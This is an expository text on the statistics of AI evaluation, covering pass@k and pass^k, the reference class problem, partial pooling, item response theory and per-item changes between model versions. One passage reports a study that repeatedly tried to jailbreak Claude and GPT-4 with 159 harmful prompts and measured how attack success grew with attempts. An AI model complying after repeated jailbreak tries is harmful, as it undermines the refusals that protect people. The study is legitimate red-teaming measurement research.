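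Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, explain why evaluators shouldn't estimate pass@k by substituting the observed pass rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose p is 0.5 and an evaluator makes two attempts to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. Substitution gives 0% after no passes, 75% after one and 100% after two. Weighted by how likely each result is, these estimates average 62.5%. The unbiased formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%.

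A worse shortcut is to put the benchmark-wide average into the formula, as if every item had the same success probability. This errs in the opposite direction and overstates pass@k. It also understates pass^k, because the mean of p_i^k is never less than the kth power of the mean p_i. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends checking for a large gap between these two quantities before treating repeated attempts as independent draws with a single success rate.

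In the original τ-bench results, GPT-4o passed 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks but passed only 25% of the tasks on all eight attempts. (*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites these figures but labels the 25% as pass@8 instead of pass^8. It can't be pass@8, which is never lower than pass@1.) People usually quote the drop to show how unreliable the agent was, but it also shows that GPT-4o was far more dependable on some tasks than on others. If its success probability had been 0.61 on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%.

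### A curve that no item follows

Averages over repeated attempts can also mislead about the *shape* of a curve. On an item with success probability p, the chance that all of k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially: each extra attempt multiplies it by the same factor. For the spread model, the average of these chances is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

This average failure rate falls from 50% after one attempt to 10% after nine and 1% after 99, much more slowly than the even model's, which is below 1% after seven. The model solves the easy items early, so the remaining failures come increasingly from items with a tiny p. On any given item, the hundredth attempt has the same chance of success as the first, although a developer who sees only the average curve might think that each problem becomes harder the longer the model tries.

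Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in real data. Earlier studies had reported that average success over many attempts follows a *power law*,

−log(average pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

with constants a and b. When success is nearly certain, the left side is about equal to the average failure rate. Schaeffer and colleagues went back to the results for individual items in two of these studies. In one, models from the Pythia family attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the other, researchers tried to jailbreak AI systems including Claude and GPT-4, which means getting them to comply with requests they should refuse, using 159 harmful prompts. On each problem and each prompt, −log(pass@k) fell exponentially.

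They also proved that, for large k, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of items with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it is. The spread model has a constant density, so b = 1, which matches 1/(k + 1). Llama 3 8B was an exception, but its results are consistent with the theory. Every prompt broke it within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no tail of nearly impossible prompts, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

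A power law can only hold for a limited range of k on a fixed benchmark, though, because any finite set of items has a hardest one. If that item's p is above zero, the average failure rate must eventually fall exponentially as well, and if its p is zero, the average levels off.

Results for individual items can help with forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the items' success probabilities and calculated the power law from it, instead of fitting a line to the average curve. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their relative error was about ten times smaller. But the lowest success probabilities matter most, and they have to be inferred from the fitted distribution because ten thousand attempts are too few to measure a probability of one in a million. A forecast for a much larger k therefore depends on the assumed shape of the distribution as well as the data.

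Psychologists had the same problem with learning curves. William Estes warned in 1956 that an average curve could come from an endless variety of individual curves, so you generally can't tell from a group average how individuals learn. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* gives the example of people who have to discover a rule. Each person may go from guessing to near-perfect answers in one step, but if they find the rule at different times, the group's average rises gradually.

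Averaging can produce the same false power law. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes an analysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 475 people learning new skills. An exponential curve fitted better for more than 80% of the individuals, but averaging biased the results towards a power function. Average curves can still be useful despite Estes's warning, since straight lines, for example, average to a straight line. Individual curves aren't always safer, and *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits* (Estes and Maddox, 2005) examined the risks of relying on either kind.

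### Princeton's measurements of AI agents

Evaluators of AI agents often have no data on consistency. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run.

The best-known attempt to change this is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University. The final version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the first version covered 14. The paper defines twelve metrics for four aspects of reliability: consistency, robustness to changes in the setup, the ability to predict one's own failures, and safety. The researchers ran each task five times on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which another team had found errors. They set the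 temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

Their measure of *outcome consistency* is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the observed pass rate on the task. It is 1 if all runs have the same outcome and 0 if half pass and half fail. With unlimited runs, the even model would score 0, the spread model 1/3 and the all-or-nothing model 1. With five runs the score is somewhat generous, and the even model would get 0.2 on average.

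The preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. Its scores were therefore the share of tasks on which all runs agreed, which is arguably easier to understand. Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* appears to show these older scores for 13 agents, ranging from 0.31 to 0.77, or from 8 to 20 of the 26 tasks. The agent with 8 had an accuracy of 65%. An agent with a 65% chance of passing each task would get the same result in all five runs on only about three tasks, so some tasks were clearly easier than others even for the least consistent agent.

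Agents with nearly the same average accuracy can differ in consistency. In the corrected scores from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, one agent has an accuracy of 50.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.55, while another has an accuracy of 49.9% and an outcome consistency of 0.67.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly over two years while accuracy has risen a lot. For outcome consistency, part of this gap comes from the measure itself, which scores an agent that always fails as perfectly consistent. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku has an accuracy of 20.5% and a consistency of 0.76, while GPT-5.5 has 79.5% and 0.83. These scores fit three runs per task, with Claude 3 Haiku getting the same outcome every time on 19 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21. The two agents are about equally consistent, even though GPT-5.5 succeeds far more often.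 Outcome consistency is therefore most informative for comparing agents of similar accuracy, and pass^k is more useful to a customer.

### Larger tests later in 2026

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks that involve long series of calls to web services. The share of tasks that a model solved at least once (pass@5) ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3%, but the share it solved on all five attempts (pass^5) ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The researchers infer that the leaderboard mostly ranks models by consistency.

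Some of the wider range comes from arithmetic alone. Two models with success probabilities of 0.95 and 0.8 on an item are both almost certain to pass at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but their chances of passing all five (pass^5) are 77% and 33%. pass^5 magnifies differences between success probabilities near 1 that pass@5 hides. These differences still matter to a company whose agent issues refunds or deletes records, because the company can't take back a failed attempt.

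How much retries help also depends on the benchmark. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra, at a low setting for reasoning effort, five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of using a computer. It fully solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six tasks never, so it was nearly an all-or-nothing model. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, gave seven models five attempts at each of 100 difficult programming tasks in unfamiliar code, and there the same model was much less predictable. The table shows the percentage of tasks, or of single attempts, with full marks:

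| Model and benchmark | At least one of five | Single attempt | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld | 88% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ExpertCrowd-SWE | 36% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, ExpertCrowd-SWE | 47% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, ExpertCrowd-SWE | 25% | 9% | 1% |

A model's overall score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks are not. Of the seven models, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score from run to run, with an interval of plus or minus 0.4 points (this score includes partial credit). But its results on individual tasks varied the most, and these ups and downs cancelled out over the 100 tasks.

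Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest Claude Opus 5.5 for users who can make several attempts and check them, and GPT-6 Astra for users who need a single attempt to be right. The first suggestion follows from the numbers, but the second is doubtful, because a single attempt at a randomly chosen task was slightly more likely to earn full marks with Claude Opus 5.5 (27%) than with GPT-6 Astra (23%). GPT-6 Astra's consistency helps a user who can tell in advance whether a task resembles the 15 that it solved every time.

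## When a pass rate gives the chance of success on one question

Suppose the company's model attempts each of the 200 requests from the support log once and passes 140. "The model passes 70% of such requests" is a claim about a group. When request 201 arrives, somebody will probably say that the model has a 70% chance of passing it. They may be making a forecast, that 70% is the right figure to bet on given what the company knows. Or they may be making a claim about the model, that it would pass 70% of the time if it attempted request 201 over and over, so that p_201 = 0.7.

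The forecast can be right even if the claim about the model is wrong. If the model either always or never gets a given question right, p_201 is 0 or 1, but a company that can't tell which should still estimate a 70% chance of success on the first attempt. Whether the claim is true matters after a failure, because a second attempt will also fail if p_201 is 0.

### Why the average is a good forecast for an unknown item

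The argument for the forecast has three steps:

1. The company knows nothing that distinguishes request 201 from the 200 that it tested.
2. It therefore has no reason to care about the order of the requests, and should consider any sequence of passes and failures as likely as the same results in a different order. This property is called *exchangeability*.
3. The chance of a pass on request 201 is therefore the long-run pass rate on such requests, which the company estimates at about 70%.

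The last step relies on a theorem Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. Anyone who treats an endless sequence of results as exchangeable must believe that the pass rate will settle at some value. If they learn only that value, they must use it as the chance of a pass on each item.

Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) contrasts exchangeability with the stricter frequency view of probability, which requires repeated trials under identical conditions. Support requests don't meet that condition, since some are harder than others. Exchangeability only requires that the company can't tell which ones are harder. Dawid's example is a large group of students of differing ability who sit an exam. Someone who doesn't know which students are stronger can treat their results as exchangeable and use the overall failure rate as the probability that one of them, Karl, will fail. This stops being reasonable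 once the forecaster learns that Karl is particularly bright.

The way a request reaches the model can also be evidence of how likely the model is to succeed. If an employee tries every request herself and gives the model only the ones she can't do, the company shouldn't use 70% as the chance of success on those.

### What a topic label changes

Suppose the company now sorts the 200 requests by topic:

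| Topic | Requests | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 120 | 108 | 90% |
| Macros | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 140 | 70% |

If request 201 is about a macro, the forecast should be 40%. A manager who hasn't read the request can still reasonably say 70%. Both forecasts are *calibrated*, which means that events forecast at 70%, for example, happen about 70% of the time. The manager's 70% matches the pass rate over all requests, and an engineer who reads each request and says 90% or 40% matches the pass rate for its topic.

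But the engineer's forecasts are more useful. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and somebody who knew every result in advance would score 0. The manager's average score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the engineer's is 0.6 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.4 × (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.15.

The engineer still doesn't know p_201, because the 40% for macros is another average. If short macros have a pass rate of 60% and long ones 20%, the engineer has to change the forecast again after checking the macro's length.

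### The reference class problem

The company could continue splitting the log, but different splits can give different estimates. Suppose request 201 is for a macro and comes from the finance department. The model passed 40% of macro requests, but it passed 34 of the 40 requests from finance, or 85%. Only five requests were for macros from finance, and the model passed four. Those five match request 201 most closely, but the 95% Wilson interval for their pass rate runs from 38% to 96%.

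This is the *reference class problem*. An item belongs to many groups with different pass rates, and the data don't determine which group to use. Dawid illustrates the problem with the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. An insurer can match Sam with other people on age, sex, smoking and diet. Each added detail makes the group more like him but also smaller, until only Sam is left. The problem has practical consequences in medicine. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) notes that valid methods can give the same patient very different risk estimates.

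Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects not only the view that probabilities are frequencies in groups but also, in different versions, the other main interpretations of probability. He also argues that the accounts that escape it do so by offering little guidance on what to believe or do. He proposes treating conditional probability as basic. On this view, request 201 has one chance of success given that it is about a macro and another given that it comes from finance, but no further chance of its own for either of them to match. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which conditional probability to act on.

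Dawid gets somewhat further by starting from forecasts instead of groups. If two forecasters have the same information about each item, and both remain calibrated on every subset that somebody could pick out using that information, their forecasts must eventually agree. So there is essentially one right forecast for each item, but only relative to a given body of information, and usually nobody can compute it. Dawid concludes that "individual risk" remains deeply problematic as a philosophical concept, although people can still use it in practice.

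### A model can attempt the same item again

An AI model can attempt request 201 a thousand times, whereas Sam can live through next year only once. The share of passes estimates p_201 without using any other request. Consistent with Hájek's view, p_201 is still conditional on the setup, but the setup provides a reference class that the evaluator can define exactly and make as large as the budget allows.

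Dawid extends his exam example to consider this possibility. Karl's risk of failing Statistics could be his failure rate across all exams, the failure rate of all students in Statistics, or his own failure rate over unlimited attempts at Statistics. In an AI evaluation, these correspond to the model's average failure rate across items, the item's average failure rate across models, and 1 − p_i. The last has an advantage over the other two because, once somebody knows it, the results of other students on other exams would not change it.

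Dawid then gives a reason to distrust it. Karl may gain confidence whenever he passes and lose it whenever he fails. A simple model of this is an urn that starts with one red ball for success and one green ball for failure. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The share of red draws settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the early draws largely determine it. An observer who saw only the records of many such students would find the same pattern as in the spread model, and might conclude that the students had different abilities from the start, even though they all began with a one-half chance of success.

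This objection doesn't apply to a model that starts each attempt with the same weights and an empty conversation, because earlier results can't affect later ones, but it does apply to an agent that saves notes between attempts. Reruns also stop measuring a single model's chance of success if the provider updates the model halfway through.

The value of p_i depends on what the setup leaves to chance. Software makes its random choices from a starting number called a seed. If the evaluator fixed the seed and everything else, the model would in principle give the same answer every time, and p_i would be 0 or 1. Dawid makes a similar point about a coin toss, which someone might be able to predict if they knew enough about the thumb, the table and the air. A user who doesn't know which seed the software will use should want the probability with the seed left to vary.

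Measuring p_i precisely doesn't make the next result predictable. Dawid criticises a paper on violence risk by Hart and colleagues for confusing uncertainty about the chance with uncertainty about the result. In the Hart paper's example, a player wins a card game unless the card is a diamond. The paper applies Wilson's formula to a single deal and gets an interval of 12–99% for the chance of winning. But that chance is exactly 75%, and the only uncertainty is whether the deal will end in a win or a loss.

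### Combining an item's own record with the average

Most evaluators can run only a few attempts per item. If a model passes all five attempts at request 201, its pass rate there is 100%, but five attempts are too few to trust that figure. The average over all items is much more precise, but it isn't specific to request 201. *Partial pooling* takes a weighted average of the two.

The usual method starts with a *prior*, a distribution of success probabilities across items before anyone has seen the results for this one. A convenient choice is the Beta(a, b) distribution, which has a mean of a/(a + b). After s passes in n attempts, the estimate for the item is

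(a + s) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore counts as much as a + b earlier attempts, of which a were passes. Both Beta(3, 2) and Beta(0.3, 0.2) have a mean of 0.6, but they lead to very different estimates:

| Results on the item | Beta(3, 2) | Beta(0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One pass | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| One failure | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Five passes | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Five failures | 0.30 | 0.05 |

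With Beta(3, 2), most items have a success probability not far from 0.6 (the standard deviation is 0.2). Five passes in a row may be partly luck, and they raise the estimate only from 0.6 to 0.8. With Beta(0.3, 0.2), most items are close to 0 or 1 (the standard deviation is 0.4), so even one pass is strong evidence that the model can do the item. After five passes, a company that needs a 90% chance of success would let the model handle the request under Beta(0.3, 0.2) but not under Beta(3, 2), although the average and the item's record are the same.

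The distribution across items therefore matters as well as its mean. We need at least two attempts per item to tell which of the two priors is closer to the truth, because the model is expected to pass 40% of items both times under Beta(3, 2) and 52% under Beta(0.3, 0.2).

Even the mean and variance aren't always enough to estimate the chance of success on one item. Suppose half the items have a success probability of 0.4 and the other half 0.8. This distribution has the same mean and variance as Beta(3, 2), and after five passes on an item it gives almost the same estimate, 0.79 instead of 0.80. But after five failures the estimate is 0.40 instead of 0.30, because no item has a success probability below 0.4.

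Partial pooling still requires the company to choose a reference class. If request 201 is about a macro, the company should pool it with the other macros, whose average is 40%. The method also gives estimates for exceptional items that are too close to the group average. With Beta(3, 2), an item that the model always passes gets an estimate of only 0.90 after 15 attempts.

### The two-parameter item response model

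In Dawid's exam example, Karl's average takes no account of how hard Statistics is, and the average in Statistics takes no account of how good Karl is. *Item response theory* combines the two by using the whole table of results. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use its common two-parameter version, in which model i passes item j with probability

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

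The *ability* θ_i is a single number for each model. The *difficulty* b_j is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance on the item. The *discrimination* a_j determines how sharply the chance rises as ability passes that point. (These a and b have nothing to do with those of the Beta distribution.)

If an item has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 1 has a(θ − b) = 2 × 0.5 = 1, so its chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. A model with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the chances would be 56% and 44%, and the item would barely distinguish the models. Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination had incorrect answer labels.

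If all items have the same discrimination, this becomes the *Rasch model*, which has the same form as NIST's simple equation with difficulty in place of easiness. The Rasch model adds very little to the pass rate for ranking models. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between Rasch ability and average score on one dataset, with identical rankings. If discriminations differ, two models with the same pass rate can get different ability estimates, because the items no longer count equally.

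A forecast from this formula is still a kind of average, because it gives two models with the same ability the same chance on every item. That would be wrong for OpenBuddy and Smaug. A natural remedy is to give each model several abilities, as in Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, but Hofmann and colleagues got worse results this way than with one ability per benchmark.

A more basic problem is that the company also lacks a difficulty for request 201, because the method estimates an item's difficulty from the models that have attempted it, and no model has attempted this one. Without a difficulty, the formula can only average over all the difficulties the request might have, which gives something close to the pass rate. Features of the item can help predict its difficulty, but sometimes only a little. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from various open-source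 software projects, and found that a task's project explained only 7% of the variation in difficulty.

### How well the predictions hold up

Researchers test item response models by hiding some results, fitting the model to the rest, and predicting what they hid. The hidden results can be individual answers, but they are often whole scores.

Bulut used 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, each combining a language model with a scaffold, and predicted the scores of hidden runs from other runs with the same language model or scaffold. In 36 cases, the remaining data included both the language model and the scaffold, but never together. Bulut's predictions for these cases missed the actual pass rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. Taking the mean of the same language model's other runs did about as well, with an error of 7.2 points, while adding up separate averages for the language model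 and the scaffold gave an error of 13.7 points.

Hofmann and colleagues fitted their statistical model to 102 language models and used it to follow six others through training. They tested whether a result on one benchmark predicts a language model's rank on another that tests a similar ability. With ten items per benchmark chosen to suit the language model's level, the predicted rank was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for another way of choosing ten items. Against a stronger competitor with 143 items, the average errors were nearly equal, at 8.6 and 8.7 places.

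In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They found that a short test of well-chosen items recovered the full scores with less error than random items did. Bulut similarly found that ability estimates from 25 tasks, chosen one at a time, had a correlation of 0.98 with estimates from all 500.

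These are good reasons to use item response theory to shorten a benchmark, but they are weak evidence about any single item, because errors on individual items can cancel in a total. Suppose a model always gets the same 60% of items right and always gets the rest wrong. A forecast of 60% on every item would predict its total exactly, but every individual probability would be wrong by at least 40 points.

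Tests on individual answers are stricter. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) divides the answers into five parts and predicts each part from the other four. A prediction is penalized more the less probability it gave to the actual result. The researchers used this test to choose the number of abilities per detector and settled on five. An even more direct test would compare each predicted probability with the share of passes in, say, 50 attempts at the item.

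Repeated attempts can also improve the fit. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to use probabilities as well as single passes and failures.

### Too few models for so many items

Psychologists developed item response theory for exams in which many people answer a modest number of questions. AI benchmarks usually test a few models on many items. *Data*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, lists result tables with 48 models and 12,257 items for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 14 models and 812 items for WebArena, a test of using websites.

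Adding items to a test improves the estimate of a model's ability, but a better estimate of an item's difficulty requires more models. If 15 models attempt an item once and about half of them pass, the 95% margin of error on the item's pass rate is roughly 25 percentage points. With 500 models, it is about 4 points. An item's discrimination is even harder to estimate because it depends on how the pass rate differs between weak and strong models.

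*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) fitted the two-parameter version to results from only 15 models, although the usual advice is to have at least 200 test takers. The fit never converged, and it produced abilities from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. On the ordinary scale, where a typical discrimination is about 1, a model whose ability is ten units below a question's difficulty has less than a one in 20,000 chance of answering it correctly.

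Jiang, Kwon and colleagues ran the most systematic test so far in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (July 2026). They took realistic item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and used them to generate artificial tables of results under three common item response models. Because they generated the data, they knew the true values and could check how well four estimation methods recovered them across 18,000 conditions. The methods were marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network.

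Classical estimators could become too slow or demanding to run on large benchmarks. Methods that scale to such benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties if there were few models or if the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. According to Bulut's summary, estimates of item properties were poor with 30 test takers.

Other work supports both findings. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, applied a standard package based on marginal maximum likelihood to results from 2,211 models, and it failed to converge on four of six benchmarks. In their simulations, a faster package based on variational inference was substantially less accurate than the alternatives. Their own method avoided both problems and ran at least 41 times faster than the other methods on the six benchmarks.

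The concern about bell curves is realistic too, because public leaderboards contain many closely related models. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), a set of 1,000 leaderboard models included only 50 combinations of model family and size. Still, item difficulties estimated separately from two random groups of 500 of these models had a correlation of 0.992. This shows that the estimates are precise for models like those on the leaderboard, but not that the same items would be hard for a new kind of model.

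Some evidence suggests that smaller sets can work with the simpler one-parameter version. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that difficulties estimated from 12 models remained stable when the researchers left out any one of them. This is a mild test, since any two of these estimates share at least ten models. Bulut's simulations are more informative. With 27 or 54 runs per artificial leaderboard, the estimated difficulties had an average correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. But Bulut drew the abilities from bell curves, which is the favourable case in the tests by Jiang and colleagues.

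Bulut's simulations followed a recommendation by Jiang and colleagues that any evaluator can adopt. The evaluator treats the fitted abilities and difficulties as the truth, generates an artificial table of results the same size as the real one, and checks whether fitting the model again recovers the original values. If it doesn't, the benchmark has too few models to support claims about its items. If it does, the evaluator still has to test the predictions on real hidden answers, because the artificial results were generated from the formula itself.

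## What a change in the score says about individual questions

Suppose the company's provider retires its model and offers a new version, which scores two percentage points higher on the 200 requests from the support log. The change in the average is the mean of the changes in the 200 success probabilities, and very different sets of changes have a mean of two points:

| Pattern | Requests that get better | Requests that get worse |
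|---|---|---|
| Small gain everywhere | 200, by 2 points each | None |
| Large gain on a few | 8, by 50 points each | None |
| Gains and losses | 24, by 50 points each | 16, by 50 points each |

In each case the company can expect four more successes per 200 requests. For individual requests, a true gain of two points guarantees only that at least 2% of them got better, because no request can improve by more than 100 points.

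### Flips between versions

Most comparisons of two versions use one attempt per item. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls an item a *negative flip* if the old version got it right and the new one got it wrong, and a *positive flip* if the reverse happened. The change in the pass rate is the number of positive flips minus the number of negative flips, divided by the number of items.

Published rates of negative flips aren't always comparable. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides by all items, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the items the old version got right. If the old version got 120 of 200 items right and the new version gets 12 of those wrong, the rate is 6% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

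A bigger problem is that items also flip when nothing has changed. If an item's success probability stays at p, two attempts give a negative flip with probability p(1 − p) and a positive flip with the same probability. This is why the even model, with p = 0.5, passed exactly one of two attempts on half of all items.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces these flips but doesn't eliminate them. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (*When LLMs get significantly worse*, 2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 items with the same command. The average moved by 0.02 points, but 1.3% of the items flipped. Changing the hardware or software, which in theory shouldn't affect the results either, flipped up to 2.8%. The cause is rounding error, which builds up differently depending on the order of the calculations.

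In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied AI judges that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1 did, yet it got wrong 5.7% of the judgements that the older version had got right. To rule out noise, they ran each model in the related Gemini Flash series three times, and the overall agreement varied by less than 0.1 points. But individual judgements can vary even when the average is stable, so some of the 5.7% may be noise.

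Even a gap between two averages can disappear when the tests are repeated. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports two gaps between model versions that relied on a single run of each older model. The researchers ran the tests again about a day later and found only one of the gaps again.

### Three upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator needs repeated attempts with both versions to tell real changes from noise. Xu and Wu have the best data of this kind, with 50 attempts per item from each of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their 900 items are 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH hard, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. They compared every pair of models.

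For each item, Xu and Wu compared the two pass counts with *Fisher's exact test*, which gives a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the version had no effect. With 500 items and the usual threshold of 0.05, up to about 25 unchanged items could fall below the threshold by chance. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg method for *false-discovery control*. It ranks the n p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/n, and accepts the first k items as changed. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted changes should be false.

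They also required a change of at least 20 points in the observed pass rate. This minimum matters mainly for items near 0 or 100%, where a rise from 0 to 8 passes out of 50 (16 points) can be significant. For an item near 50%, a change must be almost 30 points to be significant under the corrected test. Lowering the minimum to 10 points would have raised the share of items counted as changed by at most two percentage points in any comparison.

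Gains and losses coexisted in all nine comparisons:

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
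| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Omni-MATH hard had the largest average gain, 7.3 points, but six of the 100 problems got reliably worse. Some changes later reversed. On the same benchmark, 23% of problems changed in the first upgrade and 24% in the second, but only 15% differed reliably between GPT-5.4 and Sol. The last three rows reuse the answers behind the first six, so they are not independent evidence.

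Between 54% and 80% of items were "practically equivalent", meaning the 95% confidence interval for the change lay entirely within 20 points of zero. The results for the rest were inconclusive.

As a final check, Xu and Wu used a *permutation null* to see what the method would find if the versions were identical. For each item, they pooled the 100 results, randomly labelled 50 as "old" and 50 as "new", and repeated the classification. They did this 1,000 times. In at least 95% of the rounds, the method classified no item in a comparison as changed, so chance differences between attempts can't explain the results in the table.

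A change in the provider's service could still explain some of it. Over about two weeks, Xu and Wu collected all of one model's answers before starting on the next, so a server update in between would look like a difference between versions. Running GPT-5.4 again at the end would test for this.

### What a single attempt would have shown

Xu and Wu also drew one of the 50 attempts at random for each item and model, and compared the resulting flips with the full classification. The counts below cover all three upgrades, so each of the 900 items appears three times:

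| Classification from 50 attempts | Flipped to correct | Flipped to wrong | Did not flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably better | 120 | 8 | 127 | 255 |
| Reliably worse | 10 | 87 | 105 | 202 |
| Practically equivalent | 25 | 26 | 1,817 | 1,868 |
| Inconclusive | 66 | 54 | 255 | 375 |

Of the 255 cases in which an item got reliably better, 127 showed no flip and eight flipped from correct to incorrect. We should expect this even when the improvement is large. If an item's success probability rises from 0.4 to 0.8, comparing one attempt at each probability gives a positive flip 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8), a negative flip 8% of the time (0.4 × 0.2), and no flip the other 44%.

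Negative flips are also poor evidence that an item got worse. Only 87 of the 175 negative flips, about half, were on items that had reliably got worse. A company that investigated every flip of this kind would spend much of its time on items that had not reliably got worse.

The same single attempts still estimate the average change reasonably well. Positive flips outnumbered negative ones by 46 across the 2,700 cases, a gain of 1.7 points, compared with 1.2 points in the full data.

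### A loss that depends on the scoring rule

Formatting accounts for nearly all of the 3.9-point fall on IFBench between GPT-5.5 and Sol, an unusually clear explanation for a change in score. IFBench's official grader can score the same answers in two ways. Strict scoring checks each answer exactly as the model wrote it, while loose scoring repeats the checks after tidying superficial formatting. Under loose scoring, Sol was 0.04 points behind GPT-5.5.

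The counts of individual answers agree with this. Each model gave 15,000 answers, and Xu and Wu classified the failures:

| Model | Wrong answers | Format failures | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4,528 | 771 | 5 |
| Sol | 4,534 | 1,352 | 3 |

Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from answers in the wrong format. This would still be a problem for a company whose software reads the answers automatically, but a person reading them might hardly notice. Individual items may still have changed under loose scoring, because large gains and losses that cancel out could also produce an average change of 0.04 points.

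### Why these shares are not general rates

Xu and Wu chose benchmarks where the models neither always pass nor always fail. They tried eleven candidates with 30 items each and ten attempts per item. A benchmark qualified if at least 35% of its items had a pass rate between 10% and 90% for at least one of the three models. Omni-MATH hard reached 70%, but MMLU-Pro only 7%.

This is a sensible way to study change, because an item that every version always passes can't reveal any. But as Xu and Wu acknowledge, the shares in the table therefore don't apply to arbitrary workloads. If most of the company's requests are easy for both versions, the results will change for far fewer of them.

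Kübler and colleagues show that the flip rate depends on which questions are included. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a compressed version on MMLU-Pro, and 15% of the questions flipped. When they removed questions whose results had never varied in ten earlier attempts by the original model, the flip rate rose to 24%.

### The Reliable Change Index

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, approached the same problem with a tool from clinical psychology. A therapist who gives a patient a questionnaire before and after treatment wants to know whether the difference is larger than the questionnaire's measurement error. Jacobson and Truax proposed the *Reliable Change Index* (RCI) for this purpose in 1991. In Cacioli's version, a benchmark item takes the place of the patient:

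RCI = (p̂_new − p̂_old) / S_diff

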